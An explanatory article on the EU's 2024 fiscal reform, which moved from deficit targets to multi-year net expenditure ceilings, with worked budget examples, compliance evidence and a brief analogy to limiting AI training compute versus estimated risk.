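# The EU's 2024 fiscal reform: limiting government spending instead of deficits, and what it suggests for limits on AI

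## What did the EU's fiscal rules limit before 2024, and what changed?

The European Union's fiscal rules limit how much its 27 member governments may borrow. They date from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which prepared for the euro, and the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a body of EU law that set procedures for applying the treaty's limits. For most of their history, the rules set yearly targets for the budget deficit, the amount by which a government's spending exceeds its revenue. In April 2024 the EU replaced these targets with a ceiling on the growth of each country's spending over several years, reasoning that a government decides what it spends but only partly decides its deficit. The treaty still limits deficits and debt, and the spending ceilings are now the main means of meeting those limits.

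### Why countries that share a currency limit one another's borrowing

A country with its own currency bears most of the consequences of its own borrowing. If its government runs a large deficit and pushes up inflation, its central bank can raise interest rates, and the people who gained from the extra spending also pay the higher rates. In the euro area, the European Central Bank sets interest rates for every member. One government's deficit barely affects inflation across the area, so the bank has little reason to respond to it. *Assessment of EU fiscal rules* (2019), by the European Fiscal Board, a five-member panel that advises the European Commission (the EU's executive), treats this as an opportunity for free-riding, because the borrowing country keeps all the benefit of its deficit while the whole union bears the cost of higher real interest rates.

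Rising government debt can also endanger the currency. If governments keep adding to their debt, the central bank may come under pressure to finance them, and if it does, it can no longer keep prices stable. The treaty forbids the European Central Bank from financing governments, but the ban is easier to keep if governments never need the money.

The treaty's drafters supplemented the rules with a "no-bailout" clause, under which each country must repay its own debts, and expected lenders to charge reckless governments more. But before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders charged euro governments much the same rates whatever the state of their finances. In January 2009 the Greek government planned a deficit of 3.7% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year). By November 2010 the official figure for 2009 was 15.4%. Between September 2009 and May 2010 Greece's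 ten-year borrowing costs rose by 3.4 percentage points, and from mid-2010 investors also pulled back from other countries that depended on foreign lenders. The European Fiscal Board concluded that the no-bailout clause had never been credible. Banks hold large amounts of their own government's bonds, so a default would set off a banking crisis that other countries could not ignore. That left the EU relying largely on its fiscal rules to discourage reckless borrowing.

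### A government budget in numbers

In a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion, the government might collect €450 billion in revenue, mostly taxes, and spend €460 billion on pensions, schools, soldiers and everything else except interest on its debt. That €460 billion is its primary spending. Interest adds €20 billion, bringing total spending to €480 billion, so the government runs a deficit of €30 billion and borrows that amount. Its debt is all the past borrowing it has not yet repaid. If it owed €570 billion at the start of the year, it owes €600 billion at the end.

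Now suppose that the economy has a weak year and GDP comes in 2% lower.

| € billion | Normal year | Weak year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 980 |
| Revenue | 450 | 441 |
| Primary spending | 460 | 461 |
| Interest | 20 | 20 |
| Deficit | 30 (3.0% of GDP) | 40 (4.1% of GDP) |
| Debt at the end of the year | 600 (60% of GDP) | 610 (62% of GDP) |

Tax receipts fall roughly in line with GDP, and more people claim unemployment benefit, so the deficit grows by a third even though policy has not changed. Economists call these taxes and benefits automatic stabilisers because they soften the downturn without any new decision. The government takes less from households and firms, and pays them more, when their incomes fall. The swing in the table is about the usual size. The European Commission's *Vade Mecum on the Stability and Growth Pact* (2019), a handbook to the old rules, reports that the average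 member state's budget balance worsens by about 0.5% of GDP for each 1% by which output falls short of its normal level, with a range of 0.30% to 0.63% across countries.

A government required to keep its deficit at 3% in the weak year would have to find nearly €11 billion in spending cuts or new taxes during a downturn. Such a policy is pro-cyclical, meaning that it amplifies swings in the economy when it should dampen them. Many later changes to the EU's rules were attempts to avoid this.

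### What 3% and 60% mean

In a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty, the member states set two reference values: 3% of GDP for the yearly deficit and 60% of GDP for the debt. The country in the table is exactly at both values in its normal year. A government may still exceed 3% if the excess is exceptional and temporary, for instance in a severe recession. It may also owe more than 60% if its debt is falling towards that level at a satisfactory pace. The rules are meant to catch what EU officials call "gross errors", budgets so far out of line that they endanger other countries.

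The 3% deficit value and the 60% debt value are consistent only at a certain rate of growth. If GDP grows by 5% a year in cash terms (that is, counting inflation), a government that owes 60% of GDP can borrow about 3% of GDP every year without raising its debt ratio, since 5% of 60 is 3. In the example, GDP would reach €1,050 billion the following year, another €30 billion of borrowing would take the debt to €630 billion, and the ratio would again be 60%. If GDP grew by only 3% a year in cash terms, a deficit of 3% every year would push debt towards roughly 100% of GDP. A country can thus keep to the deficit value indefinitely and still far exceed the debt value, which is one reason why the Pact required more than a deficit under 3%.

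### The old Stability and Growth Pact

The Pact had two parts, called arms. Under the preventive arm, governments in ordinary times committed to budgets close to balance or in surplus over the medium term, and each year they submitted a programme showing how they would get there. The corrective arm applied to governments that had crossed the treaty values. It set the steps and deadlines of the excessive deficit procedure, in which the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, tells a government to correct its budget and can eventually fine a euro member that does not.

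At first the targets applied to the headline balance, which is recorded government revenue minus spending. This worked badly in the slow years after the dot-com bubble, when meeting a fixed deficit target meant tightening budgets in a slump. In 2003 the finance ministers suspended the deficit procedures against France and Germany, a decision the European Court of Justice later overturned. In 2005 the EU rewrote the Pact around the structural balance, which is the headline balance adjusted for the state of the economy and excluding one-off items such as the proceeds of a sale.

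To make the adjustment, officials estimate the output gap, the percentage by which actual GDP is above or below what the economy could produce at normal capacity. They multiply it by the country's budget sensitivity, which is 0.5 on average, and subtract the result from the headline balance. In the weak year above, the headline balance is −4.1% of GDP and the output gap is −2%, so the structural balance is −4.1 + 1.0 = −3.1%. This is almost the same as in the normal year, as it should be, because policy has not changed.

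Before the reform, each country had its own medium-term objective for its structural budget balance. For euro members, the objective could be no looser than a deficit of 1% of GDP. In a separate 2012 treaty, governments tightened this limit to 0.5%, except for countries with low debt and low long-term risks. Countries that fell short of their objective had to close the gap in yearly steps, with 0.5% of GDP as the usual benchmark.

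The structural balance depends on an estimate of the economy's normal capacity, which nobody can observe. The European Commission's *Communication on orientations for a reform of the EU economic governance framework* (2022) lists the frequent revision of such figures among the weaknesses of the old rules. The European Fiscal Board found that the estimates available just before the financial crisis had made the 2007 budgets look healthier than they were.

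After the sovereign debt crisis, the EU added a second measure, the expenditure benchmark, as part of the "six-pack", a set of six laws from 2011. It capped the yearly growth of government spending, excluding interest and a few other items. A government that had reached its medium-term objective could let this spending grow as fast as the economy's medium-term potential, while other governments had to keep it below that rate. Any government could exceed its limit if it raised taxes to cover the difference, so the benchmark did not restrict the size of the state.

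The EU already limited spending before 2024, through the expenditure benchmark. But the Commission assessed each country on the benchmark and the structural balance together, and when the two disagreed, the overall judgment was open to argument. The European Fiscal Board said that overlapping requirements led to "cherry-picking", in which governments met whichever target was less demanding and escaped the consequences of missing the other.

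The six-pack also required countries with debt above 60% of GDP to reduce the excess by one-twentieth a year on average. For a country with debt at 100% of GDP, that meant a reduction of two percentage points a year. The Commission often waived this requirement, citing other factors such as structural reforms. The Board found that average compliance across all the numerical rules rose modestly, from 57% in 1998–2007 to 63% in 2011–2018. It did not firmly credit the reforms for the gain, because nobody knows what governments would have done without them. It recommended keeping one long-term anchor, the debt ratio, and one working target, a ceiling on spending growth.

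### From suspension to the laws of April 2024

The Commission opened a review of the rules in February 2020. A month later, the EU responded to the pandemic by activating the Pact's general escape clause, which let every government depart from the Pact's budgetary requirements. The EU prolonged the clause after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it remained active until the end of 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Pact legally stayed in force throughout, but its ordinary targets did not bind for four years.

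Governments came out of the pandemic owing much more than before. By November 2022 several had debts above 90% of GDP and two were above 150%. For a country at 150%, the one-twentieth rule would have required debt to fall by 4.5 points of GDP in a year. The European Commission acknowledged that high-debt countries could not manage this, because cuts on that scale would hurt growth and make the debt harder to sustain. It suggested giving each country its own path for bringing debt down, and measuring progress by spending alone.

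The draft laws followed on 26 April 2023. The European Commission's *Commission proposes new economic governance rules fit for the future* (2023) made multi-year spending targets the "single operational indicator" for judging national budgets. The member states' ambassadors settled a common position on 21 December 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's *Towards a reform of the economic governance framework*. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in February 2024, and members of the European Parliament approved it on 23 April. The same Council source dates the Council's adoption of the legislation to 29 April. The main regulation took effect the next day, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1263* (2024), and the European Parliament's *New EU fiscal rules approved by MEPs* gives September 2024 as the date for the first national plans.

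One of the package's three acts, Regulation 2024/1263 *on the effective coordination of economic policies and on multilateral budgetary surveillance* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), replaced the preventive arm. Under it, a government writes a plan for four or five years, and the Council sets a path for the growth of that government's net expenditure, which is its spending minus interest, revenue from new tax measures and several other items. The Commission then assesses compliance using net expenditure alone. A national parliament may still use the structural balance to guide its own budget if domestic law requires it.

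The second act, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (2024), amended the corrective arm. Under it, a country with debt above 60% of GDP counts as reducing it fast enough if it keeps to its spending path. This test replaced the one-twentieth rule. The third act, a directive, revised the minimum standards for national budget institutions, such as the independent bodies that check government forecasts.

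The reform changed the measure the EU uses to guide budgets from year to year, but it kept the old limit on deficits. The values of 3% for deficits and 60% for debt remain in the treaty protocol, and the Commission said from the outset that it would not change them. The excessive deficit procedure also remains. For countries whose deficit exceeds 3% of GDP, the Council of the European Union kept the old benchmark of a yearly structural improvement of at least 0.5% of GDP, with some temporary allowance for higher interest costs. A government can therefore keep to its spending path and still face a procedure because its deficit is too large.

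### The same choice for artificial intelligence

Lawmakers who want to limit artificial intelligence also have to decide which quantity to limit. One option is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A developer chooses how much compute to use, much as a government chooses how much to spend. The public worries about harm, and the quantity closest to that worry is estimated risk, a judgement, ideally a probability, of how likely an AI system is to cause a given harm. That risk depends on what the model turns out to be able to do, who uses it and how well other people protect themselves. An input limit applies to something the regulated party chooses, such as spending or compute, while an outcome limit applies to a result that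 also depends on chance and on other people, such as a deficit or a level of risk. The EU has moved its yearly steering of budgets from outcomes towards an input, and the question for AI is whether the law should likewise limit compute, or limit the estimated risk itself.

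## Why limit what a government spends rather than its deficit?

The European Parliament and Council gave their reasons in recital 13 of the preamble to Regulation 2024/1263. They wanted a single indicator to make the rules simpler and more transparent. They chose net expenditure because it leaves out automatic stabilisers and other "expenditure fluctuations outside the direct control of the government". They added that such an indicator leaves governments room to soften economic swings.

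The recital contains two arguments. One is about responsibility, since a government decides how much to spend on schools and soldiers but not how much money a given tax rate will bring in. The other is about the business cycle. Belu Manescu and Bova (2020), in *National Expenditure Rules in the EU*, a discussion paper from the European Commission's economics department, point out that much of a government's revenue moves with the economy, while many kinds of spending do not. If the limit applies to spending, a fall in revenue increases the deficit, but the government does not have to react.

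### One budget under two rules

The country in the earlier example expected a GDP of €1,000 billion and a deficit of €30 billion. Suppose growth is two percentage points below or above the forecast, and the government changes nothing. One rule holds the recorded deficit to 3% of GDP every year. The other caps primary spending at €460 billion, not counting changes in spending on unemployment benefits caused by the state of the economy.

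| € billion | Slump | As forecast | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 980 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Revenue | 441 | 450 | 459 |
| Primary spending | 461 | 460 | 459 |
| Interest | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Deficit | 40 (4.1% of GDP) | 30 (3.0%) | 20 (2.0%) |
| Under the deficit rule, the government | must find 11 | is at the limit | may spend 11 more |
| Spending that counts towards the cap | 460 | 460 | 460 |
| Under the spending rule, the government | is at the limit | is at the limit | is at the limit |

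In the weak year described earlier, a 3% deficit limit would force the government to find €11 billion. It may have to cut more than that, because cuts also shrink the economy. If each euro of cuts lowers GDP by one euro, and the budget loses half a euro for each euro of lost GDP, the government has to cut about €23 billion to reach 3%. GDP falls to €957 billion, and debt ends the year at 62.5% of GDP, slightly above the 62.2% it would have reached without cuts. If each euro of cuts lowers GDP by only half a euro, debt ends the year at 61.6% of GDP. Austerity in a slump can therefore lower or raise debt relative to GDP, depending on how much cuts reduce GDP, which economists dispute. In both cases it deepens the slump.

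The deficit rule may do more damage in a boom than in a slump, though booms get less attention. It lets the government spend another €11 billion when the economy needs no help. If the government uses the money for permanent pay rises and growth then returns to normal, revenue drops back to €450 billion, the pay rises remain, and the deficit is €41 billion. Under the spending rule, the government has to save the extra revenue. The deficit is then €20 billion in a boom and €40 billion in a slump of equal size, which adds up to the same €60 billion of borrowing as two ordinary years.

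The structural targets that the EU used from 2005 would have avoided both mistakes if officials had been able to estimate the output gap accurately. In a 2016 paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, *A proposal to revive the European fiscal framework*, Claeys, Darvas and Leandro compared the Commission's spring estimate of the yearly change in each country's structural balance with its estimate a year later. From 2003 to 2014, the average revision was 0.71% of GDP in the ten "core" countries among the EU's older members, and 1.84% in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Both averages were larger than the improvement the rules usually required, which was 0.5% of GDP a year.

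A spending ceiling also requires an estimate of how fast the economy can grow over the medium term. But Claeys and colleagues found that economists usually revised this estimate by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year, apart from the Commission's estimates in the crisis year of 2008. Because public spending is roughly half of GDP, an error of 0.3 points in permitted spending growth changes the budget balance by about 0.15% of GDP.

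Before 2008, Spain had a housing boom and its public spending grew fast, yet the structural estimates available at the time suggest that it was complying with the structural balance rules. Claeys and colleagues applied their own spending rule to the data that officials had in 2004–07 and found that it would have held back spending in Spain, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom, while allowing Germany and Sweden to spend more. After 2009, it would have allowed Germany, Ireland, Spain and the United Kingdom to spend more than they did. The test was only partial, because the economists lacked data on tax changes and could not spread out the cost of public investment as their rule requires. They also designed the rule after the crisis, knowing which countries had got into trouble.

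### Where the idea came from

The proposal is more than twenty years old. Claeys and colleagues trace it to the French economist Jean Pisani-Ferry, who argued in 2002 that the EU should pay less attention to each year's deficit and more to whether a country could sustain its debt. In 2006 Brück and Zwiener simulated the German economy and suggested replacing the Stability and Growth Pact's deficit rule with a spending rule tied to debt targets. The same year, Anderson and Minarik argued that a spending limit is harder to manipulate than a cyclically adjusted deficit.

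Eight years before recital 13, Claeys and colleagues were already using almost the same words. They wrote that spending in cash terms is "under the direct control of the government" and that the general price level is not. Their rule had a formula:

permitted spending growth = medium-term potential growth + inflation target − 0.02 × (debt ratio − 60)

A country with potential growth of 1%, an inflation target of 2% and debt at 110% of GDP could raise its spending by 1 + 2 − 1 = 2% a year. The one-point deduction for high debt tightens the budget by about half a percent of GDP each year, close to what the old structural benchmark required. A government that overshot the limit would have to make up the difference in later years. To keep spending above the limit permanently, a government would have to raise taxes, and any tax cut would have to be matched by lower spending.

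The tax condition closes a loophole that would let governments replace spending with tax breaks. A government that may not spend €1 billion on housing grants can often achieve much the same with €1 billion of tax breaks for housing, and the deficit grows just as much. Belu Manescu and Bova cite a 2010 report by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which found that tax breaks increased sharply in some countries when governments adopted spending rules. The EU's definition of net expenditure addresses this by deducting the yield of new tax measures.

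In 2018 a group of French and German economists proposed a similar spending rule as part of a wider plan for the euro area. A government that budgeted above its ceiling would have had to borrow the excess through junior bonds instead of paying a fine. Holders of these bonds would be the first to lose money if the country could not repay, so investors would have demanded a higher interest rate. A VoxEU column called the group's plans for sharing risk among countries insufficient, but accepted that a spending rule has merit because it targets something that governments can control effectively. A Bruegel column from the same debate also called for targets under governments' direct control, and listed several other groups of economists who had recommended much the same rule.

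The European Fiscal Board made a similar recommendation in 2019. *New life for an old framework* (Darvas and Anderson, 2020), a study requested by the European Parliament's economic committee, recommended a multi-year spending rule. VoxEU's *Revising the European fiscal framework, part 1* (2022) counted the Board's reports among a series of proposals that combined a debt target with a spending rule. Its own refinement was for a country to reduce one part of its debt faster than the rest. The 2024 reform adopted the spending ceiling that these proposals had in common, but not the junior bonds.

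### Do governments keep spending rules more often?

If governments control spending better than deficits, they should break spending rules less often. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and monitors their finances, has tested this. It found that governments complied with spending rules more often than with balance rules. According to *Expenditure Rules* (Debrun, 2014), a presentation of the Fund's research, IMF staff recorded whether each country's government had complied with each type of rule in each year from 1985 to 2012. They used the Fund's data and reports, budgets, journal articles and assessments by fiscal councils, the independent bodies that check budgets.

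*Expenditure Rules* (Cordes, Kinda and Muthoora, 2015), an IMF working paper, extended the data to 2013 and covered 33 spending rules. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for smaller government, quotes the main figures in *Even IMF Agrees Spending Caps Are Far More Effective*. Countries complied with their spending rules more than two-thirds of the time, more often than with balance or debt rules. Compliance was 72% in good economic times and 68% in bad ones. It was higher where the government directly controlled the spending the rule covered, as the argument from control predicts. Rules with a specific ceiling did best.

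Belu Manescu and Bova studied the spending rules that EU member states had set for themselves. They found 14 that covered central government or the whole public sector, and governments had complied in about 78% of cases. Ceilings set for several years at a time did better than limits on the growth rate of spending. The EU's new paths run for several years but limit growth rates, so this result supports them only in part.

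*Why Don't We Follow the Rules*, an Inter-American Development Bank study of Latin America and the Caribbean, cites a worse record for balance rules. In the years before the pandemic, more than half of the emerging and low-income countries with such rules ran deficits above their limits, and the median breach exceeded 2% of GDP. These countries differ from EU members in many ways, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 78%.

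All of these rates probably make spending rules look somewhat better than they are. Cordes and colleagues found that governments had already abandoned ten of 31 spending rules introduced since 1985. In six of those cases, the government had broken the rule the year before. Once a country gives up its rule, its later spending can no longer count as a breach. Belgium, Canada and the United States, however, gave up their rules after repairing their budgets in the 1990s, because they saw no need to continue. Debrun adds that a government can easily comply with a rule so loose that it never constrains spending.

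Compliance rates are also an imperfect measure of sound public finances, because a government can keep a spending rule while its debt rises, or break a deficit rule because of a recession it did not cause. Debrun also reports a regression of budget balances on fiscal rules, with 1,085 observations, that accounts for debt, the state of the economy and fixed differences between countries. Spending rules were associated with a primary balance (the budget balance before interest) that was higher by 0.81% of GDP, compared with 0.78% for balance or debt rules. These estimates are nearly identical, so the evidence that governments comply more often with spending rules is much stronger than the evidence that spending rules improve budgets more.

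Spending rules seem to make fiscal policy less pro-cyclical. Belu Manescu and Bova found that EU governments generally amplified the business cycle between 1999 and 2016, but did so less where they had a spending rule. The reduction was larger where the rule had a firm legal basis, independent monitoring and consequences for breaches. A weakness of such studies, which the two economists acknowledge, is that voters who want careful budgeting may produce both the rule and the careful budgets.

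### When to judge the action and when the result

Halac and Yared (2018), in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, study this choice in general terms. In their model, a principal makes a rule for an agent who knows more than the principal but has a bias. The principal can base the rule on the agent's action (the instrument) or on the result of that action (the target). Their main example is a central bank that favours too much stimulus, but they note that fiscal rules divide in the same way, as some American states limit spending or tax rates and others limit deficits. The model fits budgets if the EU is the principal, a government is the agent, spending is the action, and the deficit (spending minus revenue) is the result.

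In the model, the government receives a signal, which the EU does not see, that revenue will on average be either Δ above normal or Δ below it. Actual revenue varies around that expectation with standard deviation σ, so a small σ means that the government forecasts well. The EU later sees both spending and the deficit, but it cannot work out which signal the government received, because any level of revenue could have followed either one.

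In the model, the EU wants spending to match revenue, and its loss is half the square of the gap between them. The government's loss has the same form, but the government prefers a deficit of α. Halac and Yared take this bias towards deficits as given. Claeys and colleagues list the usual explanations, including impatience, competition for votes and the "common-pool" problem, in which each ministry or region gets the full benefit of its own spending but bears only a fraction of the cost.

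In the model, the EU cannot pay the government to comply. It can only threaten penalties that hurt both sides, such as a fine that weakens an already weak budget. The model also assumes that the bias α is at least 2Δ, so the government's temptation is large compared with its inside knowledge, and that the harshest penalty is at least about 2.1 times α².

The best spending rule is then a simple ceiling, set at the level that suits an average year, with the harshest penalty for exceeding it. The government always spends exactly up to the ceiling, so it never suffers the penalty. The drawback is that the government does not use its inside knowledge, since it spends the same whether it expects a good year or a bad one.

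Under the best deficit rule, the government suffers the harshest penalty whenever the deficit exceeds a threshold. The government then uses what it knows about revenue, spending more when it expects more. But it still overspends by some amount κ, which is smaller than α. Revenue also sometimes falls short of its forecast, which pushes the deficit over the threshold. The EU then has to impose a penalty that hurts both sides, even though the breach was partly bad luck, because the threat would no longer deter overspending if the EU waived it.

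The formulas in the paper imply that the deficit rule is better when

Δ² > κ² + 2Pq

where P is the cost of the penalty and q is the probability that the government suffers it. The left-hand side is the value of the government's knowledge. The right-hand side is the cost of the remaining overspending and of the penalties. Halac and Yared prove that, if the total variability of the shock stays the same, there is a single cutoff for σ. Below it the forecasts are precise enough for the deficit rule to win, and above it the spending rule wins. A stronger bias shifts the balance towards the spending rule, and a harsher available penalty shifts it towards the deficit rule.

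As an illustration, suppose a typical revenue shock is 1% of GDP, the bias is 2% of GDP (the smallest the model allows for a shock of that size) and the penalty is 10, somewhat above the minimum of 8.3. The model then gives a cutoff of about 0.46% of GDP for σ, so the deficit rule is better only if the government can foresee at least roughly four-fifths of the variance in revenue. With a stronger bias, it would have to foresee even more.

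When the model is applied to budgets, its principal always wants spending to fall with revenue. That makes sense if the revenue loss is permanent, but in a temporary slump it would be the pro-cyclical mistake from the table. A slump lowers inflation, so a central bank with an inflation target will stimulate the economy, while a government with a deficit target has to cut spending. For temporary shocks, the case for limiting spending rather than the deficit is therefore stronger than the model suggests.

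The model also assumes that the penalty for breaking the ceiling is harsh enough to deter everyone. Claeys and colleagues doubted that the EU could credibly threaten such a penalty, because the ministers who vote on sanctions represent governments that may face sanctions themselves. Without a credible penalty, neither rule would work as it does in the model.

The best rule uses both the action and the result. Halac and Yared describe it with two limits on the action. Below the lower limit, the agent is never penalized. Between the limits, it is penalized only if the result is bad, and above the upper limit it is always penalized. For a government, this would mean a spending ceiling that it could exceed by a certain amount as long as the deficit stayed low. This is better than a pure spending rule because a government with good reason to expect more revenue can spend more, and better than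 a pure deficit rule because careful governments are not penalized for bad luck. In the published version of the paper, Halac and Yared (2022) reach the same conclusion for a central bank that cannot commit to future policy.

The EU also combines a spending limit with a deficit limit, but it uses the deficit as an additional test, so keeping to the spending path does not protect a government whose deficit is too large. In Halac and Yared's version, spending below the lower limit would protect it.

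### Lasting shortfalls, inflation and spending that nobody decides

A spending ceiling works well when revenue falls and then recovers. If revenue does not recover, the deficit stays too high even though the government is following the rule. In the example, a permanent loss of revenue equal to 1% of GDP would add about 4% of GDP to the debt over a four-year plan. Debrun lists as a caveat that a spending rule alone does not constrain revenue, so it does not lead to any particular level of debt.

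The reform deals with this problem by recalculating the spending limit. When a plan ends, the Commission reassesses the country and proposes a new trajectory if debt is still above 60% of GDP or the deficit above 3%, according to recital 22 of the regulation. Under recital 24, a new government can submit a revised plan, and any government can request a revision if objective circumstances prevent it from carrying out the old one. But a finance minister who has lost revenue has little reason to ask for a tighter trajectory. The 3% deficit limit is therefore important, because it can force a correction before the plan ends. Belu Manescu and Bova note that economists often advise governments to combine a spending rule with a rule on the balance or on revenue.

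A debt term like the one in the 2016 formula would not quickly close the gap of 1% of GDP. Four extra points of debt, multiplied by 0.02, slow spending growth by 0.08 percentage points, which improves the budget by about 0.04% of GDP in a year. The formula's inventors accepted that this correction is slow, so they added a separate one for overspending. That second correction would not apply to a government that lost revenue without overspending.

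Inflation creates a different problem, because the EU's paths limit spending in cash terms. If a government may raise spending by 3% and prices rise by 2%, it can buy about 1% more than the year before. If prices rise by 6%, it must buy nearly 3% less. A ceiling that rose with prices would avoid this. But officials would have to forecast inflation, and the limit would change whenever they revised the figures, as it did under the old expenditure benchmark.

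Claeys and colleagues regarded the squeeze as an advantage. Their rule sets the ceiling as if inflation were always on target, so real spending falls when prices rise too fast and grows when they rise too slowly, which helps the central bank. This argument is convincing when an overheated economy is driving up prices, but weaker when imported energy suddenly becomes more expensive. Prices then rise while households and firms are getting poorer, so the ceiling tightens during a slump, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

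Governments also have only partial control over their spending. Parliaments set the rules for pensions and sick pay, but the cost each year depends on how many people qualify. Defenders of spending rules respond by excluding the items governments control least, such as interest and cyclical unemployment benefits (the part that depends on the economy), and by letting governments correct overruns later. These exclusions bring back some of the guesswork the reform was meant to remove, because the EU excludes only the cyclical part of unemployment spending and officials have to estimate it. In 2014 France estimated this part at 0.2% of GDP, and a year later it revised the estimate to 1.3%. Claeys and colleagues would have excluded all unemployment spending, reasoning that no government would put people out of work in order to spend more on benefits.

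Investment is often the easiest spending for a government to change within a year. It can delay a railway more quickly than it can reform pensions, so if a ceiling binds, it may cut the railway first. According to Belu Manescu and Bova, the IMF's study of 33 spending rules found that public investment fell where governments adopted them, but only in emerging economies, and that countries with such rules also invested more efficiently. That is mildly reassuring for the EU. Claeys and colleagues wanted to protect investment by spreading a railway's cost over the years it is in use, as companies do, and the old expenditure benchmark averaged investment over four years. The definition in recital 13 has no such adjustment, so a railway built with a country's own money counts in full while it is under construction.

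## How is a country's spending path calculated?

A spending path is a list of maximum growth rates, one for each year of a country's plan. The path the Commission recommended for the Netherlands in November 2024 allowed net expenditure to grow by 3.5% in 2025, 3.3% in 2026 and 3.0% in each of the next two years. To calculate these rates, officials decide which spending counts, estimate how much the budget must improve to bring debt under control, and convert that improvement into a growth rate.

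### What counts as net expenditure

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union define net expenditure as government spending minus six items. Two are interest and the cyclical part of unemployment benefits, which governments control least. The definition also excludes one-offs, such as emergency repairs after a flood, because they have no lasting effect on the budget. It excludes spending that EU funds reimburse in full because such spending adds nothing to the deficit or the debt, according to the European Commission's *Fiscal Statistical Tables* (2025).

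National co-financing is the share of an EU project that a government must pay itself. It adds to the deficit, so the reasons for excluding the other items do not apply to it. This exclusion is probably meant to protect the projects. Without it, a government that had reached its ceiling could save €1 of its own money by cancelling a project to which the EU was contributing several euros. The exclusion covers only the amounts that governments have agreed with the EU institutions, so a finance minister cannot enlarge it by relabelling other spending.

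New tax measures are the only item in the list that is not spending. Deducting their yield closes the tax-break loophole described earlier and lets a government that raises taxes spend more. Only the change in yield counts, so a tax rise creates room for extra spending growth once, when it takes effect. The next year's growth is then measured from the higher level of spending.

The Commission's Dutch figures from autumn 2025 illustrate the calculation.

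| € billion | 2024 | 2025 (forecast) | Basis of the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total government spending | 498.5 | 529.8 | Official accounts |
| minus interest | 7.9 | 8.4 | Official accounts |
| minus EU-funded spending | 1.9 | 1.6 | Official accounts |
| minus national co-financing | 0.3 | 0.3 | Official accounts |
| minus cyclical unemployment spending | 0.2 | 1.0 | Commission estimate |
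| minus one-offs | 5.0 | 0.6 | Commission judgement |
| Net expenditure before tax measures | 483.2 | 517.9 | |
| Increase on the year before | | 34.6 | |
| minus yield of new tax measures | | −0.5 | Commission estimate |
| Increase after tax measures | | 35.1 | |
| Growth of net expenditure | | 7.3% | |

New tax measures cost the Dutch treasury €0.5 billion in 2025, which raised the increase in net spending from €34.6 billion to €35.1 billion. Dividing that by the previous year's €483.2 billion gives growth of 7.3%.

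### Which parts are still estimates

Most of this calculation can be checked against accounts. The Council of the European Union's *Specifications on the Implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025), also called the Code of Conduct, takes total spending, interest, EU-funded spending and co-financing from data validated by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The Commission estimates the other components.

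For unemployment, it starts from the total spent on benefits and takes a share:

cyclical spending = total unemployment spending × (unemployment rate − structural rate) / unemployment rate

The structural rate is the level of unemployment at which wage growth neither speeds up nor slows down. Economists have to estimate it because nobody can observe it. If a country spends €12 billion on benefits, has unemployment of 6% and an estimated structural rate of 5%, the cyclical part is €2 billion. If economists later revise the structural rate to 5.5%, the cyclical part falls to €1 billion. When unemployment is below the structural rate, the cyclical part is negative, and subtracting it raises net expenditure, as happened in the Netherlands in 2023.

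The revenue effect of a tax change is also an estimate, since nobody knows what the old tax would have brought in. Even officials in the same country can disagree, as when two Dutch government institutions gave the Commission different figures for 2025 and 2026 because they assessed some measures differently.

The estimated items are small relative to total spending, but the ceiling applies to spending growth, which even small items can change noticeably. For the Netherlands, a €1 billion disagreement over a tax measure changes the growth rate by 0.2 percentage points. One-offs can matter more. The Commission forecast Dutch net expenditure growth of 4.5% in 2026, excluding €8.5 billion of expected one-offs. Counting them as ordinary spending would have raised the figure to about 6%. The new indicator is much less open to dispute than the structural balance, but governments and the Commission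 can still disagree about estimates and one-offs.

### How much must the budget improve?

If a country's debt exceeds 60% of GDP or its deficit exceeds 3%, the Commission sends the government a reference trajectory before it writes its plan. Other governments can ask for "technical information", a simpler form of guidance. In both cases the calculation starts from the way debt changes over time. Leaving aside some smaller items,

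change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio − primary balance

where growth is in cash terms. If a country owes 100% of GDP and pays 3% interest while its economy grows by 3%, its debt ratio stays the same when the primary balance is zero. If growth drops to 2%, the government needs a primary surplus of about 1% of GDP to keep the ratio from rising.

In an ordinary debt sustainability analysis (DSA), economists take the budget as given and estimate how risky the debt is. To set a spending path, they work in reverse and find an improvement in the structural primary balance (the structural balance before interest) that would make the risk acceptable. *The DSA Methodology in the New Economic Governance Framework* (European Commission, 2024) describes the method for the first round of plans.

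The projection begins with an adjustment period, normally four years, in which the government improves its budget balance in equal steps. It then assumes ten years without new policy, in which revenue stays roughly constant as a share of GDP and spending changes only with the cost of an ageing population. The government must therefore tighten enough during the adjustment to absorb ten years of rising pension and health costs. The Commission assumes that each 1% of GDP of tightening lowers GDP by 0.75%, and that output returns to its normal level within three years of the end of the adjustment. It also assumes that interest rates and inflation move over ten years towards the values that financial markets expect.

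On these assumptions, debt must be falling by the end of the adjustment period and keep falling for ten years, or stay below 60% of GDP. It must also do so in three adverse scenarios, which begin in the year after the adjustment:

- The structural primary balance worsens by 0.5% of GDP over two years and stays at the lower level, apart from ageing costs.
- The gap between the interest rate and the growth rate is permanently one percentage point wider.
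- Market interest rates rise by one point for a single year, and by more for countries with high debt.

The debt equation implies that a permanently wider gap between interest and growth adds 1% of GDP a year to the debt of a country that owes 100% of GDP, while the weaker balance adds 0.5%. The assumption about interest and growth is therefore the more demanding of the two for heavily indebted countries.

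The Commission also tests the path by simulating 10,000 sets of random shocks to the budget, growth, interest rates and exchange rates, based on the country's own history, and calculating where debt would end up after each. In at least 70% of the simulations, debt must be lower five years after the adjustment ends than when it ends. The 70% threshold comes from the Commission's method and does not appear in the regulation, which requires in Article 10 that the risk of debt not falling be "sufficiently low".

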